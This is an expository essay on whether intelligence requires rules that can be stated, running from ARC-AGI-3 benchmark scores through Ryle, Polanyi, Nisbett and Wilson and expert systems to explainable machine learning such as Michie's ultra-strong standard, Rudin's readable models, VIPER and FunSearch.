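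These puzzles present all the evidence at once. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is interactive, so a system has to find the evidence by acting. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It must try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win.

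The score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. ARC Prize set this baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. The number of actions is a rough substitute for the experience term in Chollet's formula.

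Faisal gives these scores for the leading models in early December 2026:

| Model | Standard software | Developer's own software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

At the launch in March, the best models scored below 1%. Chollet said then that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor. By September an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used less than half as many actions on average. The foundation had expected even a successful system to need far more actions than people. It did not call the model generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite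 goals, which real life often lacks. But on the measure Chollet's foundation chose, a trained system now learns these games with less experience than people need.

The action count leaves out priors, however. A model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing, and its developers may also have trained it on many similar games. ARC Prize keeps the test games secret so that no one can train on them directly, but it has no way to subtract what similar games contributed. Chollet's formula penalises only information relevant to the task, so practice on a thousand similar games might lower a model's score a lot, while an encyclopedia's worth of general knowledge would lower it little.

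Small networks trained only on the puzzles come closer to a fair test. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes one that started from random weights, trained for an hour and a half, and solved 44% of a public set of the original puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions another, with 76 million weights, that reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. These networks began with almost no knowledge, and their results are respectable but far below those of the large systems. Much of the gap may be due to what the large systems had already learned.

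The two columns of the table differ in what the model can remember. With the standard software, it keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The developer's software also preserves its hidden reasoning, which raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that it still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort and the standard software. Remembering what earlier moves had revealed helped more than thinking harder about the next one. A system can't learn a game efficiently if it keeps forgetting what it has found out, so even a pure measure of learning depends on what the system stores.

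### When stored skill speeds up learning

Chollet accepts that experience matters. His formula measures intelligence by how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience. He denies only that this skill, once acquired, adds to the system's intelligence. That position is harder to maintain because stored skill can affect later learning.

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment that makes this view hard to believe. He showed monkeys two different objects, one of which always had food under it, for six trials, and then started again with a new pair. A monkey could only guess on the first trial of each problem. That trial showed it which object had the food, but in the early problems the monkeys still did little better than chance on the second trial. After about 300 problems, they chose correctly on the second trial about 97% of the time. They had learned to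 stay with an object if it had food under it and otherwise to switch. Trial and error had given them a stored rule, and the rule let them learn new problems of the same kind very quickly.

Chollet's formula can treat that rule in two opposite ways. He regards knowledge about the world as a prior, which lowers a system's score, but he regards built-in learning strategies as part of intelligence, so they don't lower it. If the monkeys' rule is knowledge about this kind of problem, it raises their priors and may cancel out the benefit of learning faster. If it is a learning strategy, trial and error made them more intelligent. Chollet admits in a footnote that the boundary is subjective, because knowledge makes skills easier to acquire. His basic set-up avoids the difficulty by giving the system a blank memory at the start of every task, though he notes that the definitions could be extended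 to learners that carry knowledge from one task to the next.

Current systems can still learn after training has fixed their weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. It tries a few actions at a time, then records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code in files that it can consult later. Earlier training had stored the ability to work this way in the weights. Chollet's paper calls the fixed network that training produces a "skill program" and attributes the intelligence to the training procedure, but this fixed network learns new games with the help of its files.

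Chollet could reply that the network and its files are now the intelligent system, and that its training is part of its history, as evolution is part of ours. That seems reasonable, but it means that trial and error can store intelligence as well as skill. How much of each a system has stored depends on how much its learned rules help with tasks that are new to it.

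## The view that skill without words is ordinary in people

People who hold this view don't think a system is any less intelligent for being unable to state the rules it follows. Most people can't explain how they recognise a face or time a joke either, and nobody thinks they are less intelligent for it. Someone could accept this view whether they think intelligence is the skill itself or the ability to learn it.

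### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known argument for the view in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He was attacking the belief that to act intelligently is to think of a suitable rule and then carry it out. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose an action is intelligent only if the person has first considered, intelligently, a rule for doing it.
2. Considering rules is itself something people do well or badly. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, asked why a hero about to save a drowning man doesn't find himself thinking of a cooking recipe.
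3. By step 1, then, the hero must first consider a rule about which rules to consider, and before that another one, without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series, so nobody could ever act intelligently.
5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Ryle compared this to borrowing. If nobody had any money to begin with, nobody could get a loan.

A similar regress begins when someone tries to apply a rule. A weak chess player could memorise every maxim a master knows and still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position. Another rule for choosing between maxims would only give him one more rule to apply. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the point with an instruction manual, which is useless to anyone who doesn't already know how to use a screwdriver. People must therefore be able to do some things without applying a rule.

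The main objection is that people can know a rule without considering it. In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact, that a certain way of moving is a way to ride. We constantly use facts without thinking about them, as when we turn a door handle. If that is right, hardly anyone needs to accept step 1, and the regress does not start.

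Ryle had already dismissed the appeal to "implicit" knowledge as an evasion, because a fool might have that knowledge without knowing how to use it. Psychologists who model the mind as a computer can fairly reply with Dennett's point that intelligence must be built from parts that are not intelligent, and one of those parts can apply the rule. Jerry Fodor defended theories of this kind, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, he conceded that he was "in trouble" if Ryle was right to reject mechanistic answers to such questions.

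The objection is a bigger problem for Ryle than for the view. On Stanley and Williamson's account, the only way a cyclist can express the fact she knows may be to ride and say "this way". On Fodor's, her rules may be in a part of her mind that she can't report on. Either way, she is still a skilled cyclist who can't state the rule. Ryle also accepted that someone could always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and denied only that the skilled person has to be the one who explains it.

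### Polanyi's cyclist

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the term "tacit knowledge" and summed it up as the fact that we can know more than we can tell. He argued from how people direct their attention. Someone hammering a nail relies on the feelings in her palm but attends to the nail. If she attends to her palm instead, she is likely to miss, much as a pianist stumbles when he starts watching his fingers. So she can't describe what she is relying on while she relies on it. She could describe it afterwards, but anyone who used her description would have to rely on other unnoticed things to understand and apply it. Polanyi concluded that knowledge can never be wholly explicit.

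His most famous example was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the side she is falling to, and the resulting curve pushes her upright. Polanyi gave the rule: for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. In symbols, with *r* for the radius of the curve, *v* for speed, *g* for gravity and θ for the lean:

r = v² ÷ (g × tan θ)

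At a lean of five degrees, the formula gives a turning radius of about 10 metres at 3 metres per second and about 42 metres at 6 metres per second. Hardly any cyclists know the formula, and nobody could learn to ride from it.

Polanyi did, however, state the rule for balancing a bicycle. The sociologist Harry Collins objected that balancing is tacit only because our brains are too slow to use the formula while riding, whereas a machine could follow it. Collins thought riding in traffic was a better example, because it depends on social conventions that vary from place to place and keep changing. His objection seems right, because Polanyi's argument shows that people can't make everything explicit at once, but it doesn't show that any particular rule must stay unstated.

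### Reber's artificial grammar

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber tried to produce tacit knowledge in the laboratory. He drew a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the entrance to the exit spelled out a permitted string of letters. Every string had to begin with T or V, for example, and some letters could repeat only in certain places. Reber asked volunteers to memorise a set of permitted strings without telling them that there were rules. Afterwards he told them about the rules and asked them to sort new strings into those that followed the rules and those that broke them. They got about 79% right, where guessing would have given 50%, but they could say very little about how they did it. Reber concluded that they had absorbed the structure of the grammar unconsciously.

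Other psychologists doubted this. In 1984 Don Dulany and colleagues had volunteers mark the part of each string that made it acceptable or unacceptable. Treated as rough rules, the marked parts could account for the volunteers' accuracy. Reber's group replied that people required to mark a part will do so whether or not it guided their judgement. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau showed that volunteers who had studied only permitted pairs of letters could sort whole strings nearly as well as those who had studied whole strings. Since people can often recognise pairs they have seen, much of their knowledge might be conscious and show up when experimenters ask about pairs rather than grammar.

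Some of this knowledge does seem to be unconscious. Zoltán Dienes and colleagues found in 1995 that people did better than chance even when they believed they were guessing. Barbara Knowlton and colleagues reported in 1992 that patients with amnesia sorted strings about as well as healthy people, although they were much worse at recognising strings they had studied.

The volunteers couldn't state Reber's grammar, but it is doubtful that they had learned it. They may have learned many fragments that gave mostly the same answers. People who perform as if they were following a rule may be unable to state it because they aren't following it.

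### Wrong reasons

Reber's volunteers knew that they couldn't explain themselves very well. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered evidence that people often explain their own choices readily but incorrectly. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

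In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the rate of intended answers from 10% to 20%. Most students still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

To find out where such explanations come from, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long job application and rate the applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had never seen the application, guessed how details like these would affect someone. The readers' reports correlated with the outsiders' guesses at between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is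 perfect agreement and 0 is none. Both groups were nearly perfect about what had affected ratings of the applicant's intelligence. But the readers' reports of what had made them like her correlated with the actual effects at −0.31, so the details they said mattered more tended to have mattered less. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people explain themselves from common beliefs about why anyone does things, rather than by observing their own thinking.

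Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective and thought the participants might have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

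The best evidence against Nisbett and Wilson comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each home described by nine features such as size and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a repeat, while decision scientists had predicted only 0.44. It was 0.57 when people chose between films. Outsiders who saw all the same choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices. So people seem to have some access to their own decisions that an onlooker lacks.

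These tasks made introspection easier, though, because the features were listed by name and around half of the people choosing homes relied on just one. Even so, only about 35% correctly reported their whole method of combining features, compared with 17% expected from guessing. People seem to report an influence well when they already regard it as a reason, and badly when it is something like the position of a stocking on a table. Most skills come with no list of features, so skilled people's accounts of them are likely to be less accurate than the reports in these tasks. Language models also give wrong accounts of their own methods, but on this evidence, that alone can't show that they lack intelligence.

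### A wheel that improved without being understood

Groups can accumulate skill that none of their members could explain. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues gave French students a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. It had four spokes, each with a sliding weight. Placing the weights close to the axle made the wheel easier to turn, and placing them off-centre could give it a better start. These two effects determined its speed. The students worked in chains of five. Each made five attempts and passed the last two settings, with their results, to the next student. Everyone's pay depended partly on how well the next student did.

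Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour on the first student's last attempt to about 146 on the fifth student's, close to the maximum of 154. Students also took a ten-question test on which wheels would go faster. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 and the last 4.5, a little better than guessing. Successive students made the wheel faster by keeping the settings that worked, but the last students understood it no better than the first.

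In another 14 chains, each student also wrote down a theory of the wheel for the next one, but the wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a one-factor theory mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and ended up knowing more about that factor and less about the other. Writing down an incomplete rule can therefore do harm if the next person trusts it.

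The researcher Olivier Morin pointed out, however, in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that an imperfect understanding is still an understanding, and that learners don't tinker at random. The students' hunches led them to keep the wheel's balance point mostly at the centre or towards the upper right, which was the sensible region to explore, and selection among their attempts produced the rest of the improvement.

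### Experts and the systems that interviewed them

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer at Berkeley, thought that expertise as a whole works without rules. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), they wrote that a beginner at chess follows rules about things anyone can pick out, such as how many pieces each side has. With practice, the player notices things that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side, and later sees at once whether the issue is attack or defence. For an expert, the right move comes to mind without deliberation. The brothers saw no reason to think the beginner's rules still play any part, and said that an expert who goes back to them performs haltingly.

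The Dreyfus brothers thought each experience changes the connections in the brain, and that the changed brain then responds to a new situation without consulting any separate record. Experience changes a neural network's weights in much the same way. The brothers rejected the theory that experts look up similar cases in memory, which is roughly what Herbert Simon believed, because it doesn't explain what makes two cases similar and because experts respond too quickly and easily to be looking cases up.

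They had some evidence. In a test they described in 1986, the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard about once a second, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. But that was one player, and other evidence suggests that experts also gain from deliberate calculation. Jerad Moxley and colleagues found in 2012 that the moves even expert chess players chose after thinking were better than the first ones that came to mind. AlphaGo Zero was also far weaker when it played without search.

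Engineers ran into the same difficulty in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice by applying hundreds of if–then rules. They got the rules by interviewing specialists. According to Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of this work at Stanford, a specialist would typically state a rule, then remember an exception when shown a case the rule got wrong, and then another, until his knowledge began to look like thousands of special cases. Bloomfield, in *More comments on rule induction*, agreed that experts often can't account for their own expertise, and criticised the idea that knowledge is an object an interviewer can extract from someone's mind. Donald Michie and others instead tried having a program derive the rules from an expert's examples.

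Still, the interviews sometimes worked. Bloomfield thought a persistent interviewer could draw out some tacit knowledge by making the expert justify everything. MYCIN, a Stanford program with about 500 rules, recommended treatment for serious infections. In a 1979 trial, eight specialists judged recommendations from MYCIN and from doctors for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing which were the program's. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, and no more than 62.5% of any doctor's. The Dreyfus brothers' claim that rule-based programs never reach expert level was therefore too strong. Specialists who can't recite their rules on request may still be able to work many of them out, given enough time and an interviewer.

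### What people share and machines lack

All this makes it hard to deny that a machine is intelligent just because it can't state its rules. Ryle might still have denied it, because he thought an intelligent performer has to be ready to notice mistakes, correct them and build on successes. For that reason, he thought neither a clock that keeps good time nor a trained circus seal that performs its tricks perfectly was intelligent. He also distinguished training from drill, which produces blind habits, and rewarding a network millions of times looks a lot like drill. But a machine can pass Ryle's test without explaining anything, because the test concerns what a performer does. A fixed network that turns a Go position straight into a move doesn't correct itself, but an agent that records its rejected hypotheses and tries something else does, at least within the task.

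The parallel with people is weaker as a reason to trust a learned system. A passenger doesn't ask a taxi driver to state the rules of steering, but she relies on the fact that he has a body and brain like hers, learned to drive much as other drivers did, and was licensed by an authority she trusts. A learned system lacks some of these grounds for trust.

People have similar bodies and brains, which give them a similar sense of what matters. Dreyfus and Dreyfus illustrated this with what they called a legend, about a network that the army trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on photographs held back from training but failed on a new set. In the original photographs, those with tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. A recruit would almost certainly have known that the lesson was about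 tanks. Defenders of the parallel between people and machines can answer that language models have picked up much of our sense of what matters from human writing, though a program trained only by self-play has not.

The brothers argued that human specialists respond alike to new cases because they started from similar lessons, whereas two networks can agree on every training case and then give completely different answers to new ones. Language models are also less prone to this divergence, since their makers train them on much of the same text. But identical copies of a model share its faults, so a fault in a widely used model can affect all its users at once, whereas an incompetent surgeon endangers only her own patients.

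Institutions for judging skill are easier to supply. Ryle observed that teachers, examiners and employers judge other people's abilities every day, and a machine can take far more exams than any person. But a driving test lasts less than an hour and may include no fog. The examiner assumes that someone who drove sensibly in rain will slow down in fog, because people generally do. Nobody has the same grounds for assuming this about a machine.

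Defenders can point out that institutions already certify performers with different bodies and no language, such as detection dogs, but a 2011 study found a problem that ordinary certification had not exposed. Lisa Lit and colleagues had 18 certified dog-and-handler teams carry out 144 searches of rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. They had told the handlers that there might be targets and that red paper would mark some of them. Handlers reported at least one find in 123 of the searches. Either the dogs had responded to their handlers' expectations or the handlers had seen alerts that weren't there.

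Defenders' better answer is that a machine can be tested in ways a person can't. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of position only across many shoppers, because nobody can make the same choice twice without remembering the first time. An examiner can restore a network to the same state before each trial and offer it the same four pairs of stockings in all 24 possible orders. The results will show whether it favours the right-hand pair, whatever reason it gives for its choice.

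## The view that a rule must be statable to be trusted

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that amoebas and physicists gain knowledge in the same basic way, by trying things and eliminating errors. Futility Closet's *In a Nutshell* (2020) quotes him on the difference: "the amoeba dislikes erring while Einstein is intrigued by it". An amoeba that swims the wrong way may die, while a physicist can publish a wrong theory, let colleagues refute it and start on another.

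Some people want a learned rule stated before anyone relies on it, because they think nobody can criticise a rule until somebody has said what it is. They want the advantage physicists have in being able to state their rules. They can still accept that a system without words is intelligent.

### Popper on criticism

Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, summed up the growth of knowledge in a short formula:

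P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

In Popper's formula, someone starts from a problem (P₁), proposes a tentative theory (TT), and eliminates errors (EE) through discussion or experiment. The result raises a new problem (P₂). Popper thought the formula also fits animals, but that language changes how errors are eliminated. Animals use sounds to express their condition and to set off responses in one another. People can also describe things, and because a description can be true or false, other people can argue about it. Without a descriptive language that exists outside the body, as a tool does, Popper thought "there can be no object for our critical discussion".

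Dennett used Popper's phrase about hypotheses dying in our stead to describe a selection process inside the head, but Popper used it to describe theories that scientists have put into words. He wrote that someone who merely holds a false belief perishes with it.

Popper also imagined a disaster that destroys all machines and everything people have learned. Civilisation recovers after much suffering if the libraries and the ability to learn from them survive, but it doesn't return for thousands of years if the libraries are destroyed too. Knowledge in a library can exist without anyone alive knowing it, and Popper thought it could exist without a human author too. A book of logarithms printed by a computer would contain knowledge even if nobody ever opened it, because somebody could decipher it.

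That example makes Popper's argument harder to apply to neural networks than it first appears. A file of weights, like a stated rule, exists outside any body. Engineers can copy it, test the copy in a simulator and throw it away if it fails, so a network is better placed than the amoeba. But they can find its errors only by running it on one case after another. A critic who has a stated rule can also work out what it implies and, if that contradicts something else, reject the rule before the case comes up.

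Nanay reports in *Popper's Darwinian Analogy* that critics have attacked both Popper's comparison of science with evolution and his account of how evolution works. The argument about criticism needs only the premise that people can't argue over a claim nobody has made, so neither objection affects it.

### Deutsch against learning from reward

The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, used these ideas to argue against the theory that intelligence is learning from reward. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) begins with how people copy one another. Someone who learns to light a fire by watching has to guess the purpose of each action, such as cutting a groove in a piece of wood. Most guesses are wrong at first, so the learner must also criticise them. Adjusting the probabilities of existing guesses isn't enough, because that never produces a new one.

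Deutsch argued that training by reward requires an objective that somebody has fixed in advance and can test. Chess programs improved as engineers narrowed the programs' search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A general intelligence could decide halfway through a game that an interesting position matters more than winning, or invent a different game. Its objectives are ideas like any others, and it creates and revises them as it thinks. Deutsch concluded that building such a mind requires giving up on training a program to meet a set objective.

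Deutsch's view directly contradicts Silver and colleagues' proposal that reward is enough. His description of chess programs fits AlphaZero well, since it beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions. His conclusion that training by reward would prevent conjecture and criticism has held up less well. Agents trained partly by reward now explore unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, guess what counts as winning and discard the guesses that fail. Deutsch could correctly reply that these agents still don't choose whether to play, but they do a good deal of conjecture and criticism.

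His views also only partly support the demand for stated rules. He accepts explanations "whether verbal or not", and he thinks nobody could prove in advance what a general intelligence would never think. He wanted people to trust such minds as they trust fellow citizens, by giving them full rights in an open society, but that is little help to a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic program.

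### Thompson's table and a theory for Martians

Donald Michie, one of the researchers who had programs derive rules from experts' examples, came to the problem through chess endgames. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) describes a 1977 demonstration in Toronto by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories. Thompson's program played king and rook against king and queen. It had worked backwards through all four million positions to find the best move in each, and stored the moves in a look-up table. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, took the queen's side in winning positions and repeatedly failed to win. The program kept separating its king from its rook, which chess players learn never to do when defending. When the masters wanted to know why, Thompson could tell them only that the move was in the table.

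Michie and Johnston asked their readers to imagine a similar table running air traffic control. One day it does the equivalent of separating its king and rook. The supervisors have to decide whether the action is clever or a mistake, and looking at the table won't help them. A program that searches ahead has the opposite fault, because it can print every line of play it considered, but nobody can digest a million of them. Michie and Johnston called the range between these extremes the "human window", where a person can manage both the memory and the calculation required. They thought it worth sacrificing performance to stay inside the window because computers, unlike people, keep getting cheaper.

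Deriving general rules from examples doesn't by itself make a program's rules understandable to people. Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* describes Alen Shapiro's study of chess endings in which Black has a rook and White has a pawn one step from becoming a queen. With White to move, there are 209,718 legal positions. A program produced a decision tree, a branching series of questions, with 83 nodes to sort these positions into wins and non-wins. Michie called the tree "an end-game theory for Martians" and said it was useless to people.

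Shapiro then built a second version in layers. A chess master looked at positions and listed the properties he needed to know. He couldn't say how he recognised them or combined them into a verdict, so the program worked that out from his examples, one concept at a time. In the finished theory, White wins if he can safely capture the rook, or if none of the following is true:

- There is a simple way to delay the pawn.
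- A black piece controls the square where the pawn would become a queen.
- White's king is in stalemate.
- There is a good threat of a delayed skewer, an attack along a line through one piece to another behind it.

Smaller trees define what counts as a simple delay or a good skewer threat. Anyone who plays chess can follow the trees, but only because a master supplied eight named intermediate concepts.

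In some chess endings the masters have no such concepts to offer. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, hoped machines could discover the concepts and teach them to people. As a start, they sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest solutions in the ending of queen against two bishops and asked them to divide it into phases. Three replied, and all asked that their comments stay private.

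In the same year Michie proposed three standards for machine learning:

- **Weak:** the system's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** the system also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- **Ultra-strong:** the system also teaches what it has learned to people, who then do better than they would by studying the data alone.

Shapiro's 83-node tree meets the strong standard but not the ultra-strong one. Researchers later applied much the same test to AlphaZero by trying to teach its ideas to grandmasters.

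### A rule that helped and a rule that hurt

It took thirty years for anyone to run a documented test of the ultra-strong standard. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, published in 2018, first needed a way to measure understanding. They defined the comprehensibility of a program, for a given group of people, as the average accuracy with which those people classify new cases after studying the program briefly and without looking at it again. Let S be the people, E a set of examples and M(E) the program that a machine learned from them. The machine then meets Michie's standard if:

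C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E)

The left side is people's accuracy after they study the machine's program, and the right side is their accuracy after they study only the examples.

The participants were 43 cognitive science students who could read Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. They imagined working in a chemistry laboratory. They had a list of invented reactions that turned one substance into another, and a few results showing which pairs of substances were "exothermic". Under the hidden rule, a pair was exothermic if two reactions in a row led from the first substance to the second. This rule has the same structure as the grandparent relation, with two kinds of reaction in place of mothers and fathers.

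Half of the students, 22 in all, had to find the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote down an attempt, and one got it right. Without that student, the group averaged 1.76 correct answers to seven questions about new pairs. They then saw the four-line program that a learning system called Metagol had produced, and averaged 5.24 on a second, equivalent test. The other students saw the program before their only test and averaged 4.33.

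The rise from 1.76 probably exaggerates the benefit. Someone who guessed at every question would average 3, so many students in the first group had presumably ticked "don't know". Both groups beat guessing once they had the program, and the second group had no earlier test to practise on. But the students already knew Prolog, and the rule takes one sentence to state. The experiment shows that a machine can teach people a rule they failed to find, but teaching them something like Go would be much harder.

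In another experiment, 78 students answered questions about programs for family relations. Those who correctly named a program for "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7, while those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. But making students think of a name before they answered didn't generally improve their scores, so naming a program correctly may be more a sign of understanding it than a cause.

Muggleton and colleagues did not think a system has to explain itself to be intelligent. They called explanation "a signature not of intelligence, but of being human". They wrote that one could imagine training a snail's neural network to play Go like an expert, but that the snail could never teach other snails to play. They accepted unreadable learning in an individual agent but not in a society that includes people.

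A correct explanation can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands and resources, because three earlier trials with the familiar version had shown no consistent effect. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these into text and pictures. For example, the rule for winning in two is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third place is free.

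The researchers compared 58 people recruited online, half of whom saw explanations while they practised. The people with explanations did better than the others on positions that a player could win in two moves (p = 0.028). There was no difference on one-move wins. On three-move wins, the people with explanations got worse after seeing them (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues proposed that a rule helps only if it satisfies two limits. One concerns the number of possible rules that a learner has to tell apart, which they put at:

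B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of clauses (separate if–then lines), m is the number of patterns a clause can follow, p is the number of basic terms, and j is the most conditions a clause can have. In this game m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so each extra clause multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Judging by participants' written descriptions of their strategies, students could handle up to four clauses, or about a million possibilities. The rule for three-move wins had seven clauses, or about 34 billion possibilities. The second requirement is that applying the rule must take less mental work than solving the problem without it. A rule for winning in one move fails this second requirement, because a player can simply look for the winning move.

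The researchers estimated the first limit from the same people whose results it was meant to explain, so it needs to be tested on other people. Their student comparison had only nine people, two of them without explanations. Even so, the harm is plausible, because people who take in only part of a seven-clause rule may follow that part where it doesn't apply, much as Derex's students went wrong with theories that covered half of the wheel.

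### Models that are readable from the start

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. An explanation added afterwards can't match the black box in every case, because then it would be an equally good model and nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person relying on it may not know which cases those are.

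Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It uses a long questionnaire and a secret formula. Rudin and her colleagues wrote a program that searches for the most accurate short list of rules, and ran it on records from Florida. The resulting list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, which is right in roughly two cases in three. A defendant's lawyer can read the whole model and object that it treats young men differently from young women, which is the kind of criticism Popper had in mind.

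Rudin thinks models that are both accurate and simple exist more often than engineers expect. Many different models may fit the same data almost equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. The cases Michie reported are mixed. In a study of 55 drugs, readability and accuracy improved together. Researchers condensed 59 machine-made rules into seven by hand, and the seven predicted new results with about 85% accuracy, compared with about 67% for learning programs working alone. But in a task about illegal chess positions, the best of five short, clear theories reached 91% accuracy, while decision trees of 40 to 50 nodes that nobody could follow reached about 98%.

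Rudin's strongest cases involve tables whose columns already have meanings, such as age or number of offences. Photographs have no such columns. In 2019 Rudin's group trained a network to identify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, and to show which bird's head or wing it had matched. This lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. A user can see which parts the network compared, but ordinary neural network layers still determine what counts as similar.

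### Copying a network into a tree

Another approach lets a network learn by trial and error, then trains a decision tree to imitate it. Osbert Bastani and colleagues published a method of this kind, called VIPER, in 2018:

1. The network learns the task by reinforcement learning.
2. A tree learns to copy the network's actions.
3. The tree performs the task itself. Its mistakes take it into situations that the network would never have reached.
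4. The network supplies the action it would choose in each of those situations, and the researchers add these to the tree's training data. Situations where a wrong action would be costly count for more.
5. The process repeats, and the researchers keep the best tree.

The tree for the video game Pong matched the network's perfect score, but the researchers made its task easier by giving it the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles instead of the raw picture. The tree also had several hundred nodes, so if an 83-node tree is already too hard for people to understand, nobody is going to learn Pong from this one.

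A computer can still check such a tree much more easily than a network. Bastani and colleagues made a smaller tree for a simplified Pong. It played perfectly in simulation, but an automatic checker found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. After dealing with this fault, they could prove that the program never loses. A rule too long for a person to understand may therefore still be explicit enough for someone to prove an important fact about it.

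Researchers have copied neural networks into decision trees mostly for simple games and control problems with a fairly small number of meaningful inputs. To copy a Go network into a readable tree, someone would first need to name the features of a position that the network uses.

### Searching for programs

A more recent method applies trial and error to the text of a program. In FunSearch, which DeepMind published in December 2023, a language model proposes changes to a short function, and a separate program runs each version and scores it. The best versions go into a database that supplies the language model's next examples. The language model's weights stay fixed, so everything the search accumulates is in code that people can read.

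FunSearch made progress on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. The grid has three values in each dimension. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. On a related problem, the researchers noticed from the code that the solution had a symmetry they hadn't known about. They restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and got a better result. This is a modest success by Michie's ultra-strong standard, because reading the machine's rule helped people do something they couldn't do before.

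The search took about a million proposals from the language model for functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor from May 2025, needs only thousands and can change files hundreds of lines long. It produced a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google preferred the formula to a network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could read, debug and predict it. Later in 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 maths problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several.

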